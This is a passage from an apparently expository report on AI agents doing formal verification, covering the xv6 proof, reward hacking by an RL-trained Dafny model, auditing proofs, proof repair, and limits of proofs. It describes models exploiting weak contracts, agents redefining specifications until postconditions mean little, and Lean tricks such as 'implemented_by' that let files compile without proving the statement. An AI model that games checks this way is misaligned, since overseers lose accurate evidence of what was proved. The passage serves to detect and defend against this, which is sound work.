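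The other problem was a crash-safety theorem that assumed the disk held a fresh copy of the original file system after every reboot. It should have assumed that the disk held whatever was there at the moment of the crash. A kernel that corrupted its disk at every power failure could have satisfied this theorem.

An agent had recorded the flaw as one bullet point in a long design document, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read in full. They learned of it near the end of the project, when they asked an agent to confirm that all current tasks were complete and to archive their documents. The agent replied that crash safety was unfinished. The project's design notes eventually came to 165,505 lines, so nobody could realistically have read them all. Asking directly whether each theorem is finished, and what it assumes, takes much less effort.

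### Specification hacking in reinforcement learning

A model can also exploit a weak specification without changing it. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write Dafny programs. In this method, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the rewarded kinds of attempt more likely.

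The tasks were programming exercises translated into Dafny, 618 for training and 265 for validation. Each had an English description, a contract and an empty method to fill in. The model wrote eight answers per training task. An answer scored 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 if it did not compile. Answers that changed the contract or contained a bypass such as `assume false` also scored 0.

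The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then examined the model's answers to five of those tasks over the course of training. In one, about packing cowbells, the contract required only that the result be at least zero, so the model returned 0. Another asked for the area left on a farm. Slightly shortened, it reads:

```dafny
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int {
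  a * b - a - b + 1
}

method solve(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)
  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
}
```

The model wrote only the assignment to `result`. Its answer is correct, but the task had already supplied the formula as a helper function, so the model did not have to work anything out. As training went on, its answers to the five tasks became short and changed little from one checkpoint to the next. Standard templates that Dafny could not verify also received the 0.1 reward for compiling.

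The check for altered contracts could not catch any of this, because the model had left the contracts alone and the tasks themselves were faulty. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for the crudest contracts, such as `ensures true`, but this rule would not exclude "at least zero".

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of tasks on how well the contract matched the description, how much of the solution the contract gave away, and how difficult the task was. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. In a new training run on them, the reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end. A later run used a larger model that could read Dafny's error messages and make up to four attempts. Its success rate rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

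These results show that a rising verification rate is poor evidence of progress until somebody has read a sample of the contracts. They don't show how much of the original 0.581 reward came from exploiting bad tasks, because five tasks are a very small sample and the filter also removed easy tasks, which would lower the reward anyway.

### Fixing the top-level statement

A reviewer's first job is to settle the final statement and every definition it depends on, and to keep them in files the agent can't edit. Rocq's command `Print All Dependencies` helps find the definitions. For a theorem that the xv6 file system stays consistent, it led to 4,035 lines of them. Reading such definitions is the most direct way to find an assumption such as that the disk is fresh.

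Agents in the xv6 project sometimes redefined abstractions until postconditions meant little or nothing. The project then put specifications and proofs in separate files, which helped, but it still relied on agents not to change the specifications.

Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, enforce the separation with Unix accounts. Their agents prove properties of distributed systems that people originally described in TLA+, a specification language. One agent writes the proof, another reviews it, and a set of scripts called the gatekeeper controls the main copy. Each runs under its own account, and only the gatekeeper's account can merge a proof. The gatekeeper does so only after the reviewing agent has accepted the proof and automatic checks have found no cheating.

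Locked files prevent an agent from weakening the contract or changing the code. They don't help if the statement itself is wrong, so the agent also needs a legitimate way to object. For example, the agent working on `ialloc` faced a false claim, and the project needed a bug report from it.

*Vero* allows such objections if the agent submits a machine-checked proof that no program can meet the specification, or that the reference code violates it. While the researchers were building the benchmark, these proofs exposed several errors that manual review had missed. Strelbytska and colleagues also accept an informal argument that a property is false, but the reviewing agent must first retrace the counterexample. In one run, the reviewing agent rejected the argument, and the other agent then proved the theorem.

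### Listing the axioms and assumptions

Searching a file for "sorry" or "assume" can miss an unproved lemma in another file. Rocq and Lean can instead list every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. Lean's command is `#print axioms`, and any "sorry" appears in its output as an axiom called `sorryAx`. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an audit that ran this command on every successful proof from three models, because neither successful compilation nor a text search shows that a proof is complete.

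Rocq's equivalent, `Print Assumptions`, takes 17 of the 81 minutes needed to build and check the whole xv6 development. It lists three axioms for the final theorem. One is the standard principle that two functions are equal if they give the same result for every input. The processor model needs the other two to describe instructions that reserve memory. If the final proof had used the axiom added for `ialloc`, that axiom would have appeared as a fourth entry.

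For Verus, a program can compare the code before and after the model's work and flag any new `assume`, `admit` or `external_body`. The comparison does not catch assumptions that were already there, so a reviewer needs to list those too.

A list of the axioms a proof uses does not include conditions stated in the theorem itself, such as `requires n < 0` or an assumption that the disk is fresh.

### Rebuilding from clean sources and rechecking

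An agent's working directory may contain altered definitions or old compiled files, so the reviewer should rebuild the proof elsewhere. The grader in *Vero* takes only the regions the agent was allowed to edit and inserts them into a fresh copy of the project. For a proof about compiled code, such as the xv6 proof, the reviewer should also compile the official source and compare the result with the bytes in the theorem, to check that the agent has not changed the kernel.

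A clean rebuild does not catch harmful text in the permitted regions. For example, Lean's `implemented_by` attribute makes the compiled program run a different function from the one in the proof. *Vero* uses fixed rules and a language model to look for such tricks.

Lean lets a file define new notation, tactics and programs that run during compilation. *AXLE* (2026) warns that these features create many ways for a file to compile without proving the intended statement. A program in the file can add a theorem that Lean's small proof checker, its kernel, has never examined. An independent checker guards against this by running the finished proof through the kernel from scratch.

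Lean proof checkers differ in what they confirm. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), lean4checker confirms only that the replayed proofs are sound, so it would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. SafeVerify also confirms that the proof matches the reviewer's own copy of the statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator makes the same checks in an isolated sandbox. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) used Comparator to check proofs by models that had full control of their container. It says a reviewer still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox.

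Using two checkers can reveal more than using one. In *OEIS Open*, Comparator confirmed every proof that SafeVerify had accepted, except submissions for five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources. When two checkers disagree, the reviewer should recheck the statement as well as the proof.

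Frama-C and Verus don't normally produce a complete proof for a small checker to replay. A reviewer using Frama-C can run a second prover on the same proof obligations, which guards against a bug in one prover but not a bug in the program that generates the obligations.

### Proving that the assumptions can be met

For `fill`, the reviewer can write a caller with a three-byte buffer and n = 3, then have Frama-C prove that the call meets the precondition. The proof fails if the contract requires n < 0. When there are more assumptions, an example can be hard to construct, and looking for a contradiction may be easier. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a tool that tries to prove that a theorem's assumptions can't all be true, as when one requires x < 0 and another x > 0.

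Another test, used in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it doesn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. A theorem about a family of mathematical functions prompted this test. Two of its assumptions contradicted each other, yet its translation back into English had passed as faithful.

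The problem is older than language models. For example, the rule "every request gets a reply" holds in a system that never receives a request. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), model checking has had an efficient automatic test for such cases since 2001.

These tests do not catch a vacuous conclusion. To find one, the reviewer can delete the proof and rerun the verifier. The vacuous postcondition in the table still passes without the loop invariants, whereas the real one fails. Strelbytska and colleagues set aside 145 of 6,070 statements translated by a conventional program, and 1,235 of 13,608 translated by a language model, as trivial or vacuous. Some true and useful statements are also easy enough to pass without a proof, so a pass is only a reason to read the statement more closely.

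An assumption can also be too narrow even if it can be met. The disk is fresh the first time xv6 starts, so a proof that the fresh-disk assumption can be met would have succeeded.

### Running the system

Running the program can show that a theorem is not vacuous, as the emulator run did for the xv6 theorem about `echo`. It can also reveal that the proof is about a corrected copy of the program. For example, if the program in use has `while (i < n - 1)`, calling `fill` with three bytes leaves the last one unset.

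A reviewer learns more from a run by also checking whether the theorem covers it. Suppose someone saves a file in xv6, cuts the power, restarts the machine and reads the file back. A correct kernel passes this test, so the run alone reveals no problem. But the flawed crash-safety theorem assumes that the disk is fresh after a restart, with the file gone, so it does not cover this run. The reviewer can find the bad assumption this way only if somebody thinks to try a restart.

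## Repairing proofs when the code or the tools change

A proof covers one version of the code, checked against one version of the specification by one version of the tool. When any of these changes, someone has to run the checker again, and the old proof may fail. Repairing it by hand can take a long time. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites the seL4 team's report that adding one feature, reply capabilities, led to about a person-year of re-verification.

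### How each kind of change shows

| Change | What Frama-C reports | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Code: the loop in `fill` now runs from the last byte to the first | The invariant that every byte before i equals v fails on entry, because i now starts at n | New loop annotations; the contract stays the same, so callers are unaffected |
| Specification: a new rule says that a stored checksum must always match the buffer | The rule fails at the end of `fill` and of other functions that write to the buffer | New contracts and proofs in many places, and probably new code |
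| Tool: a new prover version, with the same code and annotations | "Unknown" or a timeout on a claim that the old version proved | Often an extra assertion or a longer time limit |

Since "Unknown" can also mean a bug, running the old version of the tool on the current files helps. If the old version still proves everything, the new version is the cause.

A solver cannot try every combination of facts, so it uses rules of thumb to decide what to try next and can fail on a true claim. A new version of the solver may choose differently and run out of time. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) reports this problem in large verification projects, including some at Microsoft and Amazon. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports that Verus programs tend to be less affected by it than programs in similar tools.

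Proofs in a proof assistant can break too, because a tactic may depend on how the code is written. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, rewrote small Lean programs without changing their behaviour and reran the original proofs. One rewrite moved the body of a function into a new helper function. Only 2 per cent of the human-written proofs still worked after this change, because nearly all the human-written proofs began by replacing the function with its definition, which now contained only a call to the helper.

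However, the repairs were often tiny. Changing a single name in the proof fixed 109 of 139 eligible failures. The programs were very short, but the result shows that the number of broken proofs can be a poor guide to how much work it takes to repair them.

### A seven-year-old SPARK proof

Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes repairing a proof that failed with a new prover. He is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for formal proof. Seven years earlier, he had proved the correctness of code that moves data between memory buffers. The proof relied on many assertions in the code, and he had expected some of them to stop working over time.

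He knew he could repair it by finding the failing checks, retrying them with longer time limits, and adjusting the assertions where necessary. He estimated this would take several days, and had put it off for years.

Ochem gave an agent the code, the tools and his original article about the proof. After a few hints about strategy, the agent restored the proof in about an hour. He then had it reduce the prover's effort setting from level 4 to level 2 and the time limit from 600 seconds to 120. This probably makes the proof less likely to fail with the next version, since it depends less on a long search. The agent spent most of its time running the prover.

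AdaCore benefits if customers believe proofs are easy to maintain. This was also a favourable case, because the code was already correct, its annotations showed why, and the person directing the agent had written the original proof. The changes are public, though, so anyone can check whether the agent altered the contracts.

### KVerus and the Asterinas memory manager

Projects that use Verus have to deal with tool changes more often. *KVERUS* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CortenMM, the memory manager of the Rust operating system kernel Asterinas, had to catch up with Verus eight times in six months. The paper's tool, KVerus, writes missing proofs for large projects and repairs its own failed attempts.

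KVerus first records which functions, specifications and types each part of the project refers to. When a function needs a proof, KVerus follows these references up to three steps and adds the definitions it finds to the prompt, which gives the model relevant code from other files without including the whole project.

KVerus also indexes the project's lemmas and those in the Verus library. Many project lemmas have no comments, so a language model writes short descriptions from their contracts. Before attempting a proof, the model summarises what the proof will need, and KVerus searches for lemmas with similar descriptions. This search can find a useful lemma even if its name and code share no words with the goal.

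To keep up with tool changes, KVerus indexes the official Verus documentation by topic. If the documentation is out of date, a developer can add the description of a recent change by hand. When Verus rejects a proof, KVerus uses the error message and its location to choose a topic, then shows the model the documentation for that topic.

One example is a function that searches for a short list, `sub`, inside a longer one, `main`:

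```rust
while index <= main.len() - sub.len()
    invariant
        0 <= index <= main.len() - sub.len() + 1,
    decreases main.len() - sub.len() + 1 - index,
```

Verus reports that the subtraction in the loop condition might go below zero. The function's precondition requires `sub` to be no longer than `main`, but Verus checks loops separately and does not carry the precondition into them. The error message does not mention this, but KVerus detects that the error is in a loop and retrieves the documentation on loops, which explains it. The model then adds `sub.len() <= main.len()` to the loop invariant.

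Liu and colleagues tested KVerus by deleting existing proofs from three projects and having Claude Sonnet 4 write new ones. The baseline used the same model with up to ten rounds of error messages, but without the indexes. Each of the last three columns shows how many tasks KVerus solved with one source of information removed.

| Project | Tasks | Baseline | KVerus | No code from other files | No lemma index | No Verus documentation |
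|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics translated from Lean | 104 | 10 | 81 | 42 | 63 | 75 |
| Memory allocator | 89 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 2 |
| CortenMM | 166 | 5 | 52 | 10 | 7 | 22 |

Overall, KVerus solved 51 per cent of the tasks and the baseline solved 4.5 per cent. CortenMM needed all three sources of information. For the memory allocator, nearly all the benefit came from the documentation, perhaps because the model had too little information about current Verus.

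The baseline is weak because it could not look up definitions in other files, whereas a coding agent can search a project. In the *VeruSAGE* study, an agent using Sonnet 4 solved 72 to 75 per cent of 89 memory allocator tasks, compared with 56 per cent for KVerus, but each task came with everything it needed in one file, so the agent did not have to search a project.

KVerus also proved 23 CortenMM functions that nobody had verified before. The proofs total 1,387 lines, about a fifth of the module's proof code, and the Asterinas developers reviewed and accepted them. Some were longer than necessary; for example, an expert replaced one proof of more than 100 lines with one of 34.

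KVerus proved that 10 of 15 operations in a model of page-table locking preserve the model's invariants. When people examined the five that it failed to prove, they found mistakes in the specifications. One specification allowed an operation to move outside the part of the page table that it was locking, and an expert added the missing conditions.

### The effect of new Verus versions

Liu and colleagues also ran KVerus and the older tool AutoVerus on 313 small programs with three versions of Verus:

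| Verus version | KVerus | AutoVerus |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 254 | 234 |
| June 2025 | 217 | 187 |
| August 2025 | 251 | 178 |

The August version began to require a `decreases` clause in some places where older examples had none. This clause serves the same purpose as the loop variant in `fill`. Between March and August, AutoVerus's total fell by 24 per cent and KVerus's by only 1 per cent. But KVerus's total had fallen by 15 per cent in June, so the documentation did not protect it from every change. The test also required new proofs for each version and did not measure the repair of old ones.

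Yang and colleagues found a similar problem with AutoVerus. Using GPT-4o, AutoVerus solved 75 per cent of its own benchmark with a Verus version from August 2024, but 53 per cent with one from July 2025. This was partly because its prompts relied on the wording of old error messages, and partly because the newer Verus rejected some proofs that the older one had accepted.

More recent agents can fill most isolated gaps in a proof. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on concurrent Verus programs with proof code removed, including parts of the Asterinas verification library. Four coding agents using GPT-5.6 Luna filled 75 to 85 per cent of 75 small gaps, but completed only 29 to 47 per cent of 17 modules with all the selected proofs missing. This suggests that a change that breaks many proofs at once is harder to repair, although part of the difference may be due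 to the time limit, which was 20 minutes for both a single gap and a whole module.

### Recompiling xv6

Because the xv6 proofs are about compiled code, even a small change to the C source can break many of them. An extra line can move later functions to new addresses, which changes the instructions that call them and affects every proof that mentions those addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human engineers would want to repair the proofs after every recompile, but their agents repaired them within several hours each time.

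In an earlier version of their paper, Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that the project moved to a new version of the kernel's source code 26 times. They could measure the work for 25 of these updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. Together, the 25 updates took 39.5 hours, or 1.8 per cent of the project's agent time.

The agents also wrote tools to make later updates take less work. Proofs now refer to many addresses by name, and scripts regenerate the facts about each function's instructions and replace old offsets throughout the proofs.

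The longest update took 12.2 hours. Most of the kernel had moved, and the C code had gained a new check that required a change to a specification.

Good design can limit how much proof repair a change requires. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified proof checker that runs inside an operating system kernel and keeps its rules for simplifying formulas in a table. Adding 13 rules required proving each rule sound, but only two one-line edits to the proof about the C code.

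### Changing a specification or an invariant

Revising existing specifications was the slowest part of the xv6 project, because one change can affect every file that uses the specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to add the current processor core to the specifications so they could reason about processes moving between cores. This was one of the tasks that an agent never finished.

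The researchers report that even simple revisions needed careful prompts to stop agents from returning to the old design or rebuilding something that already existed. This is based on their own project, without a controlled comparison.

A code change can also require a new invariant. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes using Codex to update the proof of a garbage collector, a program that reclaims memory that other programs no longer use. The collector groups objects by age and can collect the younger ones separately. The old proof relied on the invariant that no older object points to a younger one, which held because programs could not change an object after creating it.

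The new collector supports programs that can make such changes, so the old invariant is false. The collector keeps a record of pointers from older objects to younger ones, because if it ignored them it could reclaim a young object that was still in use. Codex proposed a new invariant, that every such pointer is in the record. Wang decided that this was the right condition, and Codex did much of the repetitive work of proving that the collector preserves it.

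This took 59 hours of agent activity and 415 human prompts, on top of earlier work by people. Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C code still assumed the old invariant, so the proof about that code did not cover the programs that the new collector was meant to support.

Changes now take little work mainly when the specification can stay the same, as with most recompiles, small refactorings and many prover upgrades. The agent then has a fixed goal, and the proof checker can confirm that the agent has reached it. Even larger moves between tools are now feasible. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that agents ported a verified C compiler from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. When an invariant or a specification has to change, agents can propose a new version and update the proofs, but an expert still has to decide whether the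 new version is right. None of these projects repeated a change like seL4's reply capabilities, so it is unclear how much of that person-year an agent would save.

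## What a correct proof leaves uncovered

Even a sound, up-to-date proof of the statement people wanted is a proof about a mathematical description of the system, and the real system can do things that the description leaves out. For example, programs often use a function like `fill` to overwrite a password they no longer need. If nothing reads the buffer afterwards, the C language lets the compiler delete the writes, because the program's output stays the same without them. The password then remains in memory. The proof is still valid and the compiler has no bug, but nobody stated the requirement that the bytes disappear from the physical machine.

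Any other failure of `fill` would come from a mistake elsewhere. An unverified caller could pass an n larger than the buffer, the compiler could mistranslate the loop, or a disk controller could write to the same memory at the wrong moment.

### Errors in the hardware model

A proof about machine code needs a model of the processor. If a real processor does something that the model rules out, the system can break even though the proof succeeded. If the model allows something that real processors never do, the proof has to cover impossible events and may fail.

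The xv6 project found an error of the first kind in the Sail model of RISC-V. When a program uses a page of memory, the processor can record this by setting "accessed" and "dirty" bits in the page's entry in the page table. The model wrote the entry back without checking that it was still valid. Suppose one core is about to set the dirty bit when a second core clears the entry to free the page. The first core then writes its old copy back, and the program regains access to memory that may now belong to another program.

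Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the error because they could not prove their invariant about page tables. Their fix combines the check and the write into one indivisible step. The model's developers agreed that the problem was real.

The second bug was in the tool that exports the Sail model to Lean. In Sail, "A and B" skips B if A is false. The exported Lean version always ran both, so B could change the processor's state when it should have been skipped. An agent found this while translating the xv6 proofs from Rocq to Lean. The original Rocq proofs did not use this export, but the Lean proofs would have been about a slightly different processor.

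To look for the more dangerous kind of error, Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared the model with three implementations: the emulator QEMU, a VisionFive 2 board, and a simulation of the CVA6 processor. Each test is a short assembly program that leaves its results in a 4 KB page of memory. For every page they observed, they proved in Rocq that the model can produce the same page. Tests in which several cores race for the same memory can end in different ways, so each proof constructs an order of events that leads to the observed result.

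These tests check that the model allows what the implementations did. They would probably not have found the dirty-bit error, where the model allowed too much. They can also miss a rare order of events that never occurred during testing. The tests of the disk and the serial port ran only on QEMU, because the other two implementations have different devices.

Some limits come from choices in the model. In the model, all cores see writes to memory in a single order, although a core may carry out its reads out of order. The RISC-V standard also permits processors that reorder writes, but the theorem does not cover xv6 running on them.

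A proof's hardware model can also leave out a component entirely. RISC-V processors may keep recently used instructions in a cache that is not automatically updated when memory changes. When xv6 loaded a new program into a page that had held another program's code, a core could still run the old instructions. The kernel needed an extra instruction, `fence.i`, to prevent this. The xv6 proof exposed the bug because its hardware model includes this cache. The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that cache management was correct, so it could not have exposed such a bug.

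### Configuration

A RISC-V processor can either set the accessed and dirty bits itself or interrupt the kernel so that the kernel can set them. Under the standard, the processor starts out interrupting the kernel, and the kernel must set a configuration bit called ADUE to have the processor set the bits itself. QEMU starts with the processor setting them, to stay compatible with older software.

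Xv6 relied on the first mode but never set the bit. Its developers had tested it only on QEMU, which starts in that mode, so they saw no failure. On a processor that follows the standard, the kernel would have received interrupts it could not handle. The proof exposed this configuration error because the Sail model follows the standard. If the model had copied QEMU's starting mode, the proof could have succeeded without the fix.

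The final theorem still assumes that each core starts at a fixed address, that the processor supports certain optional features, and that memory holds the kernel's exact bytes at every power-on. The theorem would not apply if, for instance, a bootloader changed those bytes.

### Compilers and runtimes

Proofs about source code usually depend on an unverified compiler, and testing has found thousands of bugs in compilers such as GCC and LLVM. Many languages also need a runtime, support code that every program uses for jobs such as allocating memory.

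The proof of the round-trip theorem for the Lean compression library assumed that Lean's runtime, which is written in C++, was correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing the library revealed a buffer overflow in that runtime. Fuzzing also revealed a denial-of-service vulnerability in the library itself, which no specification had ruled out. It found no out-of-bounds array reads in the C code that Lean had generated from the library.

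### The code around a verified component

Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern nearly a decade earlier. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three keep copies of data on several servers. The researchers spent more than eight months on the search, which specifically included bugs in the verified protocols, and found none there. They found 16 elsewhere:

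| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and clients | 11 | A server crashed because it assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request |
| Specifications and a test case for client programs | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that a repeated request takes effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal from the operating system could make the tool accept an incorrect program |

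One of the Chapar bugs shows how a valid proof can depend on a false assumption. Chapar is meant to ensure that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. Suppose client A stores "NA" under the name `key` and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under `key-effect`. Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, a network protocol that can deliver a packet twice, and applied every copy. A late copy of A's first update could therefore change `key` back to "NA". Client C would then see the reply but not the request. The algorithm is correct on a reliable network, but UDP does not provide one.

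In Verdi, a client could put a line break and the text of a second request inside a key. After that, the server returned the wrong values for other keys.

The faulty components typically had only a few hundred lines each, so testing them thoroughly is practical. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit, PK, that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. But they designed it after studying these bugs, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it would find new ones. The three systems were research prototypes, and the study concentrated on their source code and specifications, so it may have missed bugs in other trusted parts.

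Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems they studied, but many in the records of mature unverified systems. In a mailing-list reply, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that the comparison should be with systems checked by other techniques using the same resources. Fonseca and colleagues did not make that comparison, so their study is good evidence about where bugs in verified systems lie but weaker evidence that proof is the best use of a budget.

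Extending a proof to the surrounding code can expose bugs there. An earlier project verified a NAT, a program that lets several machines share one internet address, but assumed that the software beneath it was correct. *A Formally Verified NAT Stack* extended the proof to the packet-processing framework and the network driver, and found bugs in both.

Code can also differ from its verified model. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, proved in Rocq that any transaction the network accepts will be able to pay its fee. The proof covered a model of the rules. Programmers then implemented one of the checks in C++, and a node on the test network crashed because a transaction could not pay its fee.

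The C++ program runs transactions in parallel, using account balances that may be out of date. It records what each transaction assumed about a balance and reruns the transaction if the assumption was false. The new check read a balance without recording the right assumption, so the program did not always rerun the transaction when it needed to. The proof used a model without parallel execution, so it could not reveal this bug.

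Category Labs later proved that the C++ function is equivalent to the model. The matching check in Rust remained unverified, and the fee theorem also relies on seven assumptions about how the rest of the system executes transactions. The formal specification also helped Claude Opus 4.8 find the bug without writing a proof. Claude had repeatedly failed to find it from the code and the English design, but succeeded when Category Labs gave it the formal specification and explicitly asked for a counterexample.

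### Properties that nobody stated

Proofs can cover a large amount of code without showing that it computes the right result. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software in SPARK, including encryption, network protocols and a messaging client, using GPT-5.5 at first and later Claude Opus 4.8. The collection has 77,700 lines of code, and SPARK's verifier proved all 49,280 proof obligations. The agents wrote about 75,900 of those lines, which account for 44,241 of the obligations. The rest belong to a hash map that a person wrote.

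These obligations differ in what they establish. For standard hash functions, AES encryption and a few other components, they show that the code computes the right result. For the network protocols and the post-quantum schemes, which are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, they show little more than the absence of runtime errors. The problems that Philipp describes have three causes:

| Cause | Case | How it came to light |
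|---|---|---|
| Nobody specified the correct output | FrodoKEM, a post-quantum scheme, encoded messages wrongly | Published test values for the larger versions of the scheme |
| Nobody specified the correct output | SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, derived the wrong keys | The first encrypted packet exchanged with OpenSSH |
| Contracts do not describe running time | Possible timing leaks, though Philipp reports no actual one | Separate timing tests |
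| The agent assumed claims it could not prove | An early version of ML-KEM, another post-quantum scheme | Human review |

The FrodoKEM code always stored two bits of the message in each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The code never overflowed or read outside an array, so every proof obligation passed. It also passed the published tests for the smallest version. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification, though the output arguably had no formal specification, since the proof covered only runtime errors.

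The SSH standard derives each key by hashing four values in a fixed order:

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session identifier)

K is a secret that both sides share, H is a hash of the opening exchange, and X is a letter that identifies which key to produce. The agent swapped H and X. The opening exchange still appeared to succeed because it depends only on H, but the two sides then had different keys, so the first encrypted packet decrypted to nonsense.

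Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without difficulty because both would have derived the same wrong keys, so the test had to use software someone else had written. Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside the English text. Mistakes like these could then cause proof obligations to fail.

The proof for FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer who did similar work by hand. This is only one comparison. Neither proof showed that the scheme produces the right output.

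Timing leaks are harder to rule out with an ordinary contract. Consider a function that compares a guess with a secret password:

```c
for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
  if (guess[i] != secret[i]) return 0;
return 1;
```

A password check that stops at the first wrong byte meets the contract "return 1 if all bytes match, otherwise return 0". But it takes slightly longer when the first byte is right, so an attacker who can measure the time can work out the password one byte at a time. A version that always examines every byte meets the same contract without this leak. Philipp used two testing tools, TIMECOP and dudect, to look for timing differences in AES, ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and other code. These tools provide evidence about the runs they examined, but they don't prove that the code has no timing leaks.

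Information can also leak through a permitted result. A function specified to return any number from 0 to 9 could return the last digit of a secret PIN. Ruling this out requires a proof that any two runs differing only in the secret look the same to an observer. The seL4 team proved a property of this kind, but the xv6 theorem describes only which outputs a single run may produce.

A proof that a system never does anything wrong may still allow it to do nothing. In Chapar, one lost packet could prevent clients from ever seeing an update. The xv6 theorem does not cover progress either, although the project did find a progress bug in the scheduler. When a core finds no process to run, it goes to sleep. The old code could turn interrupts back on too early, so an interrupt could make a process ready after the core had checked that process, and the core would go to sleep anyway.

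Category Labs found that its system was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily. The fee theorem allowed this because it required only that accepted transactions could pay their fees.

### Will Wilson's objection

Inc. Russia reports that Antithesis, the testing company Will Wilson runs, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further defects in the code with its own tests. Wilson points out that a proof does not protect against hardware failures or user mistakes. He has a commercial interest in testing and a long history with it. Lazarus (2026) describes his earlier work at FoundationDB, which simulated years of failures to find bugs before customers did.

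His account is plausible, since studies by Fonseca and colleagues and by Philipp found defects in verified systems through testing. But Inc. Russia does not say which properties his company had proved or where the defects were. A defect in unverified connecting code would fit the pattern in those studies. A defect that violated a proved property of the verified code would be more serious, because it would mean the checker or one of the proof's assumptions was wrong.

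Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports bugs in every implementation the company tested of Raft, a protocol that lets servers agree on the order of commands. The bugs broke Raft's main guarantee, despite what the company calls an investment in formal methods. Verdi also implements Raft, but Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in its verified protocol code. The likely explanation for the difference is that formal work on Raft often examines the protocol's design and leaves its implementations unproved.

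Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in three libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells high-assurance cryptography. Cryspen responded with an article about the strengths and limits of verification. To judge the proofs by these vulnerabilities, a reader needs to know whether a theorem covered each faulty function and, if so, whether the bug violated that theorem.

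Wilson is right that verified systems still need testing. The evidence supports spending much of that effort on the parts the proof assumes are correct, especially the code that connects verified and unverified components. Proof still appears useful, because eight months of searching found no bugs in the protocols proved correct.

### Writing a scope statement

A scope statement tells readers what a proof covers without requiring them to read the theorem. It should name the property, the exact version of the code, the assumptions, and any important properties that the proof excludes. Here are shortened examples for two of the proofs in this section:

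| | xv6 console theorem | FrodoKEM in SPARK |
|---|---|---|
| Property | For the listed shell commands, the console prints only permitted output, including after power failures | No overflows, out-of-bounds accesses or reads of uninitialised data |
| Code version | The exact bytes of one compiled kernel and one disk image | One version of the source code |
| Assumptions | The Rocq checker and the models of the processor, memory and devices are correct; there are eight cores; the disk writes each sector completely or not at all | SPARK's verifier and solvers, the compiler, the hardware, and the unverified code that supplies random numbers are correct |
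| Exclusions | Progress, leaks between processes, timing, hardware faults | Correct output, timing, cryptographic security |

The property should be specific, because "verified" could describe either column. The code version should include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. For a proof about source code, the statement should also name the compiler and its settings. For a proof about a model, it should say so and list the programs that nobody has compared with the model. For Category Labs's first proof, that list would have included both the C++ and the Rust checks.

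The statement should give the evidence for each assumption. For the xv6 processor model, it should list the tests on QEMU, the board and CVA6, and note that the disk tests ran only on QEMU. It should also include tests of excluded properties, such as those using the published test values for FrodoKEM, under a separate heading so that nobody mistakes them for proofs.

The person deploying the system can then compare the assumptions with the actual machine. If its processor reorders writes, for example, the xv6 theorem does not apply, even if the kernel's bytes match the hash.

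## Verified sandboxes and hypervisors for running AI systems

An AI company may run a program that a model has just written and nobody has read. It may serve many customers from the same machines and have to keep their data separate. It also has to protect its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. In each case the company relies on a boundary that must stop software on one side from reading or changing memory on the other, whatever that software does.

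The boundary can sit at several layers:

| Layer | What it separates | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Virtual machines, each with its own operating system | Controls which real memory each virtual machine can reach |
| Kernel | Processes on one operating system | Page tables and the processor's privilege levels |
| Process sandbox | One process from files and other processes | The kernel refuses some of the process's system calls |
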